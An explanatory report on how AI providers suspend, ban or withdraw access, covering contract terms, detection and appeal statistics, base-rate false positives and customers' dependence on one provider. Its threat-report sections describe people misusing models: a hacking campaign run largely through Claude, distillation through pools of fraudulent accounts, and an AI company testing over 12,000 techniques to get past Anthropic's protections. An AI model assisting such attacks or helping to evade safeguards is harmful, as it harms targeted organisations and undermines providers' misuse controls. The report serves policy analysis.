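# When AI providers cut off access: misuse control, public dependence and duties to continue service

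## What can an AI provider switch off, and by what right?

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and sells or gives away access to it. Individuals reach the models through apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider can close either route. It can block a single fraudster, drop a corporate customer or take a whole model out of service. Providers use this power as one of their main controls on misuse, but it also creates a risk for the people, firms and governments that depend on the models, because they don't control whether their access continues.

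### Why hosting creates a switch

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called parameters or "weights". With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's computers. Each request includes a login or key that identifies the account. The provider's servers check it, run the model and return the answer. If the provider stops accepting it, the next request fails, and the customer cannot restore the service from their own machines because they have no copy of the model.

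The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer may attach a licence and sue people who break it, but it cannot recall the copies. OpenAI faces the same limit with software that business customers install on their own systems. Under its *Service terms* (2026), a customer whose contract ends "must permanently delete" every copy, but OpenAI has to trust the customer to do it. A firm that cannot afford the hardware and rents an open-weight model from a cloud company still depends on a host, though it can take the same model to another one.

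### From a warning to a withdrawal

Most of a provider's options stop short of a ban. The mildest step in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's rules on what people may do with its models, is a warning, which leaves the user's access unchanged. A stricter step is throttling, or rate limiting, which keeps the account working but caps its requests, so a script that was sending a thousand requests a minute may get answers to only ten. A provider can also block a particular feature. Anthropic, for instance, uses filters to block certain outputs in real time, including in some cybersecurity work, and security researchers affected by them can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser limits.

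Suspension is a temporary block on one account or organisation. For example, if a subscriber's payment fails, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend access until the money arrives. Termination is permanent, and when the customer is an organisation it can shut out every employee at once. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a post on the developer site dev.to, relays second-hand reports of a whole company losing Claude.

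Some users lose access without breaking any rule of conduct. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries and forbids use from anywhere else. In September 2025 it also began refusing companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported places such as China, even if the subsidiary operates in a supported country.

The last two measures, retirement and withdrawal, remove a model for everyone. Retirement is planned and usually comes with notice. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it would retire Claude 2, and did so in July. Withdrawal is unplanned, as when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service in June 2026 after a US government directive (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026).

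This order reflects how much the provider takes away and from how many people, but an action that takes less from fewer people can still do more harm to any one of them. A retirement with six months' notice may be a nuisance, whereas suspending a small business's only account overnight can stop it from operating.

### Who holds the switch

The provider is rarely the only company that can cut a user off. Customers who bought Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, also had to accept a contract with Anthropic (2024), so they needed both companies to keep serving them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also let it suspend customers if one of its own vendors cuts off a service that it needs to reach them.

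When a customer buys access through a reseller, that access can also depend on the reseller paying the provider. US federal agencies can buy Claude through Carahsoft, a technology distributor, under a special version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. If Carahsoft fails to pay Anthropic, Anthropic may end the agency's access, even if the agency has paid Carahsoft, and has no obligation to take the agency on as a direct customer.

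A provider's customers can also cut off access. An employer's administrators can remove a worker from the company's ChatGPT workspace. A downstream customer, a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, can drop its own users and sometimes has to. Under the May 2025 text of its business agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules, and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act.

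Governments usually cut off access through the provider, which turns off the service when a sanctions rule or an order makes it unlawful. Anthropic's commercial terms let the company terminate immediately, on notice, if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law forbids it to serve the customer.

### What the contracts allow

The provider's right to do all this comes first from contract, and which contract applies depends on the plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans and its commercial terms to the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. A programmer who runs the coding tool Claude Code on a personal Pro subscription therefore has less protection than a colleague who runs it through the API.

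The current consumer contracts are OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, in force since 1 January 2026 (Europeans have a separate version), and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic's commercial terms for businesses date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to them by October 2026. The current version of OpenAI's business agreement is dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary, it allows suspension to meet a legal requirement, in response to a breach of the agreement or policies, or when needed to prevent harm. The May 2025 version had much the same three grounds, with "Security Emergency" as the last.

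| Contract | Grounds | Notice | Stored data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Breach; legal duty; use that "could cause risk or harm" | None promised on these grounds | OpenAI may delete the account | No refund by default; refund of unused prepaid services if OpenAI discontinues them |
| Anthropic, consumers | Suspected breach; legal duty; for a paid subscription, "any other reason" | None for breach or legal duty | Anthropic may delete it | No refund after a violation; otherwise a pro rata refund for subscriptions bought on its website |
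| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 text) | Suspension: legal duty, breach, security emergency. Termination: uncured breach, insolvency | Reasonable efforts to warn before suspension; 30 days to cure a breach | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | No refund by default; any unpaid minimum commitment usually falls due at once |
| Anthropic, businesses | Suspension: attack or risk, violation, legal bar, higher cost, vendor cut-off. Termination: at will, uncured breach, legal bar | 30 days to end at will or to cure a breach; reasonable efforts to notify of a suspension | Access ends on termination, with no set period for export | No liability for losses from a suspension |

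The thirty days' notice that Anthropic promises its business customers is useful protection if Anthropic simply wants to end the contract, but much less useful if it suspects a customer of wrongdoing. Anthropic can suspend access without notice and for any length of time, and suspension stops the service as completely as termination does. It promises to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is resolved, but only "where curable". OpenAI's 2025 terms protected business customers somewhat better, because OpenAI could not end a contract at will mid-term and had to make reasonable efforts to tailor an emergency suspension narrowly.

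Providers' terms also differ in how sure the provider must be before it acts. OpenAI's consumer clause applies if the company has "determined" that a ground exists, while Anthropic's applies if it "believes" there was a breach. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now requires even less certainty. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination for Policy Violations* preserves the wording from earlier in 2026, under which the company could act if "we learn that you have violated" the policy. The present wording is "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. The change may only describe what the company already did, since automated detection yields probabilities and a reviewer can seldom be certain. But the wording now lets Anthropic act on a suspicion that turns out to be false.

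In its general Terms of Service, as revised in May 2024, Google comes closer to promising fair procedure. It commits to giving users notice, reasons and a chance to fix the problem where it reasonably can, unless doing so would cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation.

A user who thinks the provider has made a mistake can appeal to the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this, and Google allows up to two appeals in some cases of disabled accounts, according to the tracking site No AI Lockout. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). A user whose appeal fails can turn to arbitration or a court, but the providers' terms leave little to recover. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and the cost of finding a substitute, which are the losses a cut-off causes, and cap other liability at twelve months' fees. OpenAI's consumer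 cap is the larger of twelve months' payments and $100. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let the company suspend or terminate prepaid balances along with the account. Whether a court would uphold every such clause depends on the country and the kind of customer.

Customers with enough bargaining power get better terms. In April 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved a negotiated version of OpenAI's business agreement. OpenAI can no longer suspend the service for a breach of policy, only for a legal requirement or a security emergency, and then for no longer than reasonably necessary. It must keep performing during disputes and refund unused fees if it discontinues something the agency has bought. Anthropic accepted a similar duty to keep serving during disputes in the terms it offers through Carahsoft. It also agreed to give agencies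 six months to leave any country it drops from its supported list, unless the law forbids the delay, and in most cases to delay changes to the usage policy until the next order. It kept the right to suspend or terminate immediately for breach, as far as federal law on contract disputes permits. Continuity terms are therefore commercially possible, though a small firm on the standard contract has had no chance to ask for them.

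### The grounds in use

Providers discuss misuse more than any other ground for cutting off access, and they define it broadly. Their definitions cover weapons, fraud, malware and child abuse material, but also spam, undisclosed bots and sexually explicit text. OpenAI reserves the right in its usage policies to "withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms", which would cover many things that hurt only Anthropic.

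The newest kind of misuse is abuse of the model itself, for which a person can now lose access to Claude even if no human was harmed. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which took effect on 12 November with the rest of the revised *Usage Policy*. "Can AI 'feel' pain?" (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic adopted the ban although it says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

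Legal orders and security are less controversial grounds for cutting off access. A provider cannot lawfully serve someone whom sanctions law excludes, and it has to be able to shut out an account that is attacking its systems. Unpaid bills are an ordinary reason for any supplier to stop service. More unusually, Anthropic's commercial terms allow the company to suspend a customer that it finds has become materially more expensive to serve, even if that customer has paid on time and followed every rule.

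Besides restricting customers by location and ownership, as with the supported-countries list, providers restrict what customers may build. OpenAI's consumers may not use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's business customers may not use its services to build "a competing product or service". Since Anthropic sells coding tools and office assistants as well as access to its models, many of its customers might wonder whether they compete with it. Anthropic makes the initial decision about whether a customer has broken this rule, and it can suspend a customer for a violation.

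### Safety and the duty to serve

The law has long limited some businesses' freedom to choose their customers. A common carrier is a business that offers a service to the public and must by law provide it to anyone on reasonable terms. Railways and telephone companies are the classic examples.

In competition law, an essential facility is an input that a monopolist controls and that its rivals need but cannot reasonably duplicate, such as the only railway bridge into a city. Courts that accept the essential facilities doctrine can order the owner to let rivals use the facility on fair terms.

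Both ideas would limit the freedom that makes a provider's power to cut off access useful for safety. If a provider must give thirty days' notice, a fraud ring can keep using the service for those thirty days. If it may act only on a fixed list of grounds, some people will find harmful uses that the list doesn't cover. Letting providers act quickly and use discretion therefore helps protect the people whom misusers might harm. But it also leaves a clinic or small software firm that relies on the model with no time to move elsewhere and no way to know in advance what would get it cut off.

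Anthropic's policy addresses one narrow part of this problem. It requires customers who let Claude control potentially dangerous machinery without human approval to make sure the equipment stops, or holds a safe state, "when connection to our services is lost". The policy has no equivalent requirement for the clinic's appointment system or the firm's product.

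## Does cutting off users stop misuse, and how often does it hit the wrong ones?

Providers' contracts let them act on suspicion, so it matters how often they are right and what cutting off a user achieves. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports on some of the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. These reports contain a good deal of detail about what such people were doing when the provider found them, but less evidence of whether the bans prevented any harm. Nobody outside the companies can work out from the published figures how many banned users had done nothing wrong.

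### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with software. The most reliable kind computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each uploaded image and checks it against the hashes of known child abuse images. To detect images that nobody has catalogued, the provider needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely something is to break a rule. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and a classifier 2,018. Most fraud, hacking and propaganda can't be checked against a list of known material, so providers rely on classifiers and on patterns across many requests.

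Providers can sometimes detect misuse from a pattern of requests even when each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any office worker might send. When tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, Anthropic concludes that someone is collecting Claude's answers to train another model. The company also looks at account and traffic metadata, such as payment methods and network addresses. If these signals suggest that a user is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity, and the company bans accounts that don't provide it.

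Some leads on possible misuse come from users, who can report what they see, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes. The company also gets tips from security researchers at other firms.

In serious cases, investigators then take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its specialist team reviews the activity, tries to identify who is behind it, bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve the safeguards, and shares the findings where relevant. Few bans can get that much attention. Spending just five minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or about 950 people working full time for the six months. The ban totals on Anthropic's Transparency Hub do not separate accounts that a person reviewed from those that software closed automatically, but most were probably closed automatically.

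Sharing information about misuse can matter more than banning the user, because a company that learns it has been robbed can change its passwords, whichever model the thief uses next. When Anthropic shut down a network of fake dating apps in 2026, it passed technical details to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps, and to other AI companies whose models the network was using. OpenAI shared what it knew about two influence operations with the authorities in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

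A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form, but the company sets no deadline for its reply. Users on its consumer plans who lose access for breaking the usage policy can still export their data.

### Disruption and prevention

A ban disrupts an operation if the people behind it lose a tool they were using, but it prevents harm only if they would have caused harm without the ban and don't cause it afterwards. A provider can easily observe disruption because the requests stop. It would need to know what the banned people did next to show that the ban prevented harm, and they mostly act on computers and platforms it cannot see.

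The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. A group that the company believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. The group broke into a few of them before Anthropic banned its accounts and notified the victims. The ban came too late for those few and may have spared others, but no one can say how many. It stopped the group from using Claude on those accounts but did not keep the technique from spreading. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated since then, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working.

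The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in many of them the attackers had already done serious damage by the time Anthropic acted. One group, whose methods match those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a single technology provider. When they broke into an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A ban that follows an investigation comes too late to stop a theft that fast, but it can slow the next one if the thieves do not get another account.

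The two influence operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, had achieved much of what they set out to do, even though such operations move more slowly and ought to give a provider more time. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian one had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest dated from July 2025, some fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans.

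The Russian operation got further. Its operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. After a Polish news report about one such event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, because a political figure had responded in public. The operators sent their fake email in May, and OpenAI announced in October that it had banned them.

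Closing the accounts did not undo any of this. One fake journalist's posts were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR wrote about them. The Russians did not lose much when they lost access to ChatGPT, because they had mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Much of the research that their front organisation published came from people in Latin America who did not know whom they were working for. The Iranians probably lost more. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to produce such prose a few years ago.

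Other operations had so little effect that a ban could hardly have reduced it. In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese accounts that had tried to stir up American opposition to data centres, and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI rated the campaigns 1 and 2 on a scale of how far such operations reach; the Russian one in October got a 5. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI is not neutral on the subject because it needs data centres.

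A ban is most likely to prevent harm when the provider catches someone early. ScopeCreep, a malware project that OpenAI described in June 2025, may be an example. According to the security site CISO2CISO, OpenAI said it had found the project in what looked like its early stages, and that the project's effect "may have been mitigated by quick reporting" and by partners who took down the malicious code. OpenAI was tentative about the effect and gave the ban only part of the credit.

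One advantage of hosting a model is that the provider can see what people do with it. The Russian operators used AI to save work and, in Linvill's words, "it helped get them caught". If they had written their reports to Moscow with an open-weight model on their own machines, OpenAI could not have read them. But banning an account also ends the provider's view of it, so an investigator may do better to watch for a while first, at some risk to the people being targeted in the meantime.

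We can't learn much about the typical ban from these cases. Anthropic says the operations in its September report are not typical misuse, and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, picking those for which it had enough detail. From July to December 2025 alone, it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons.

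The companies are also reporting on themselves, and catching a spy makes a provider look vigilant. But a provider loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, which also gives it a reason not to look too hard for misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors in the filing that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth.

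### Coming back

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. The method, called distillation, trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic objected because these companies had no permission, were in a country it does not serve, and were likely to end up with models that had Claude's skills without its safeguards.

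The companies got access through services that resell it and manage large pools of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

The copying continued after Anthropic exposed it. In the February report, Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek and 3.4 million by Moonshot. In the September report, it attributed over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also attributed more than 151 million exchanges over the same three months to Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

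The February figures cover an unspecified period, so they don't give a rate of growth, and any increase may only reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting the traffic. Anthropic also made the attributions itself, and they concern its competitors. But even by its account, the bans were a recurring cost that a large company could absorb.

Smaller operators come back too. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote about a Russian influence campaign it called "Stop News". OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) recounts that a year later the company was banning accounts that worked for the same campaign. This time the operators had also tried other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that such people may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone who loses access to one provider can therefore go to another, or to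 an open-weight model, from which nobody can ban them. How much they lose by moving depends on the task, since polishing a propaganda article takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw in security software.

A hacktivist who attacked European political parties in the spring of 2026 didn't need an account, because they ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The traffic therefore appeared to come from those customers. If a provider shuts off a stolen key to stop the thief, it also cuts off the customer who owns the key.

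Better safeguards inside the model sometimes worked where bans had not, but they also pushed some of the misuse to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's protections spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

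All this suggests that a ban works best on people who have little reason to persist or would struggle to get another account. Unfortunately, that also describes honest users. A freelance programmer typically has one account, in their own name, with years of work in it. Losing it can end their livelihood, while the reseller with 20,000 accounts can recover from losing one in a few minutes.

Banning a user does not prevent harm that the person can do without the model, such as a shooting. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but did not alert the police before the killings. Any chance OpenAI had of helping to prevent the deaths lay in sharing what it knew, and it is uncertain whether the police could have acted on it. Whether providers should respond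 to such cases by reporting far more users, or by banning them sooner, depends on how many of the people they flag are dangerous.

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic is unusual in publishing how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. OpenAI had no comparable table in mid-2026, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

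| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns measures Anthropic's error rate, so the figures for the second half of 2025 don't show that the company got 0.12% or 3.3% of its bans wrong.

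In the 0.12% figure, every ban that nobody appealed counts as correct. But some people never see the appeal form, some expect to lose, and some open an account with a competitor instead. Throwaway accounts also lower the figure. If a reseller creates 20,000 of them and Anthropic bans them all, the share of bans that are reversed falls, although nothing has changed for ordinary customers. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts banned in early 2026 were fakes of this kind. The 42,000 reversals would then be 3% of the bans on real customers, about eight times the share in the table.

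The 3.3% leaves out people who did not appeal, and they may differ from those who did. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, which would make wrongful bans more common among appeals than among bans in general. Fraudsters can appeal too, since filling in a form takes little effort, and that would have the opposite effect. Both percentages also depend on the judgement of the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic's figures count a ban as correct if a reviewer wrongly rejects the appeal, and as reversed if a reviewer gives a guilty user a second chance.

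Anthropic could measure more directly how often it bans the wrong users by having people outside the enforcement team review a random sample of its bans from scratch, including bans that nobody appealed. None of its four sets of figures includes such a review.

The 2026 numbers are the hardest to interpret. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at a similar rate, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Perhaps the company applied bans more broadly and caught more innocent people. It may also have hired more reviewers or become more willing to admit mistakes. The published totals are consistent with each of these explanations. Nine in ten appeals still failed, which 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, took as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people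 wrongly than let one offender through. I would not read much into that failure rate. The article assumes that most appellants were genuine heavy users but gives no evidence for this.

What counts as a wrongful ban depends on whether the test is rule-breaking or harm. Anthropic does not serve China, so under its own rules it can ban a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude to build a shopping site, even though the programmer has hurt nobody. A reviewer who checks only whether the user broke a rule will uphold that ban, so it will not appear in statistics on reversed bans.

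### When misusers are rare

Even a very accurate detector can flag more innocent users than guilty ones, because far more users are innocent.

Suppose a provider has 100 million users and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are misusers. Its detector catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else. The numbers come out as follows:

- misusers flagged: 95% of 100,000 = 95,000
- innocent users flagged: 0.1% of 99,900,000 = 99,900

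The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users, but 51% of the people it flags are innocent. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would cut off nearly all the misusers and a slightly larger number of innocent users.

Very few wrongful bans might show up in the appeal figures. If one in twenty of the wrongly banned users appealed and half of those won, the provider would reverse about 2,500 bans, or 1.3% of the total, even though most bans in this example are wrong. Anthropic's actual share is even lower, but we can't tell from a low share of reversals whether most bans are wrong.

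Human review greatly reduces the share of bans that hit innocent people. Suppose reviewers check each flagged account, clear nine in ten of the innocent users and mistakenly clear one in twenty of the misusers. The provider would then ban 90,250 misusers and 9,990 innocent people, so the innocent share would fall from about half to a tenth. At five minutes a case, checking all 194,900 accounts would take eight people about a year, which a company with 100 million users can afford. Delay is a bigger problem than staffing. The provider has to decide whether a flagged account keeps working until it is reviewed, and if it does, a thief who needs only hours will finish before the review starts.

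Repeated checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If the detector checked every user afresh each month and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 million people at least once in a year. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a security researcher or a novelist who writes about poisoners will be flagged repeatedly, while most users never will be. That lowers the number of people affected but concentrates the errors on certain kinds of legitimate work.

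The ratio of false alarms to real cases gets worse as the danger gets rarer. Suppose only 100 of the 100 million users are planning a killing, and the same detector looks for them. It finds 95, along with about 100,000 people who are not planning anything. A provider that passed every flag to the police would send them more than a thousand false alarms for each real one. If it required stronger evidence before reporting anyone, it would send fewer false alarms but miss some of the 95. No setting of the detector avoids both kinds of mistake, so a provider that keeps a promise to report more cases like Tumbler Ridge will also report more innocent people.

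Providers can respond to a weak signal of misuse with a milder step, such as throttling or an identity check, and keep bans for cases where the evidence is good. An innocent user loses a few minutes to an identity check, but perhaps a week's work to a mistaken suspension.

### Cut-offs without an explanation

Individual cases are easy to find but hard to check, because usually only the user has given an account. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had found their Claude accounts suspended on a Monday morning. According to the post, neither the employees nor the company's administrators had received any warning. Each employee got an email with a link to a personal appeal form, so alpinisme at first assumed that the ban was individual. No one had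 replied a day and a half later, according to the same post.

If the details are accurate, the company also paid for API access through a separate account with the same administrators, and that account kept working. Anthropic reportedly sent a bill for its renewal, but the administrators could no longer log in to see it. Leaving the API open made little sense if the company was a danger, and it is hard to see why the other 69 employees had to stop work if only one of them was.

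alpinisme objected that under such a policy any careless intern or angry employee could shut down a whole business. This is a fair point, but there is something to be said on the other side. If a provider only ever bans individuals, a criminal organisation can carry on under the next employee's name. That is why Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban the whole group, an approach that makes sense for a reseller with thousands of fake customers. It does much more damage to a real company that has one bad employee.

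The latest wave of complaints concerns OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected reports from users who said they lost access on 7 November. Most said they had received no email and learned of the closure from the login screen. One developer reported losing access to years of saved chats. EconoTimes did not verify these reports, and at least one cannot be literally true. A user claimed to have had a Pro subscription for five years, but OpenAI only launched that plan in December 2024. Several of the closed accounts were shared team accounts. Sharing an account can break OpenAI's terms, so the company may have been right to close some of them.

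Readers can't judge whether such bans were justified because the provider rarely explains them. Anthropic's help page lists repeated policy violations, an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban, and these are broad enough to cover almost any case. Employees of the agricultural company were left wondering whether they had been banned for talking too much about fertiliser or satellites.

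The main argument for telling users little about why they were cut off is that an explanation teaches people how to avoid detection, and the threat reports give it some support. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would get past Anthropic's protections, and then built a larger attack on the few that worked. The Russian espionage group had software that checked whether security products recognised its tools and rebuilt the tools until they did not. If a notice said exactly how they were detected, groups like these would use it to avoid being caught again. In a criminal case, a detailed notice could also warn a suspect before the police are ready, or reveal who made a complaint.

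But these arguments apply much more to how a provider detected suspected misuse than to what it thinks the user did. A reseller learns nothing new from being told "You broke the rule against reselling access", while an innocent customer then knows what accusation to answer. Some laws already require a provider to give reasons. A provider could still withhold the reason when it has evidence of an organised operation or when the police ask it to. The agricultural company's provider could have told it which rule it suspected someone of breaking, and on which of the 70 accounts, without describing its detector.

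## How dependent are users on one provider?

A suspension that slows one company down for a morning can put another out of business. The agricultural company whose staff lost access to Claude on a Monday still had its API access, so any software it had built on the API could keep running. A firm whose only product was a chatbot that ran on the suspended accounts would have had nothing to sell.

### A measure of dependence

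Three quantities determine how dependent a user is: the loss for each day without any service (L), the number of days needed to switch (T), and how well the substitute then works, as a share of what the original was worth (q). If a cut-off lasts D days and the user can switch in less time than that, then

total loss = L × T + L × (1 − q) × (D − T)

The first term is the user's loss from having no service, and the second is the loss from using a worse replacement. If service returns before the user has finished switching, the total loss is L × D.

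Suppose two firms sell automated customer support, and each would lose $20,000 a day without a model. One keeps a second provider ready and tests it every month. The other has never run its product on anything else. With invented but plausible numbers, they compare as follows:

| | Tested second provider | No second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Half a day | 20 days |
| Substitute's performance | 95% | 80% |
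| Loss from a one-day outage | $10,500 | $20,000 |
| Loss from a 30-day suspension | $39,500 | $440,000 |

The unprepared firm loses about twice as much as the prepared one in the outage, but eleven times as much in the suspension. Most of the suspension loss comes from the time it takes to switch. The firm would lose $400,000 while setting up a substitute, even if the substitute then worked perfectly.

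A firm may still reasonably choose not to prepare for a suspension. If keeping a second provider ready costs $48,000 a year and would save about $400,000 in a 30-day suspension, that saving justifies the expense only if the chance of such a suspension is above 12% a year. Many firms would guess that their own risk is lower. Real losses also build up less evenly than the formula assumes, since the first hour may cost almost nothing, while a customer who leaves in the second week may never come back.

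### Use is wide but mostly shallow

In the US Census Bureau's survey for late September and early October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six surveys. The Bureau has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order, so later answers may not be comparable.

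Payment records give a higher figure than the Census. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a share of 56.8% in October among customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, so the Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy.

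Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. An employee who uses AI only a few times a year might go a month without noticing that they had lost access.

Working time is a better measure of dependence. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported estimates from a national survey that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026 and saved 2.2% of them. In a 40-hour week, that is about 53 minutes saved per worker, averaged over users and non-users. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

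But a small group of businesses spends far more than these averages. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. A company that spends this much has probably reorganised its work around the models, though it could also be spending heavily on something it could do without. Much of that work now runs unattended. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) reports that agents account for 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. If an agent stops overnight, the company may have no employee with the time or skill to take over its task.

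### What happens when people lose access

In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimates that, in the first two business days, Italian developers with an organisational affiliation became about 50% less likely to publish a software release on the code-sharing site GitHub. It finds no systematic change in their total activity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied the same ban, reports no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, but finds that less experienced developers produced more and better work. The early model may therefore have been hindering beginners. Today's models can do far more of a developer's job, so the ban is weak evidence of what developers would lose now.

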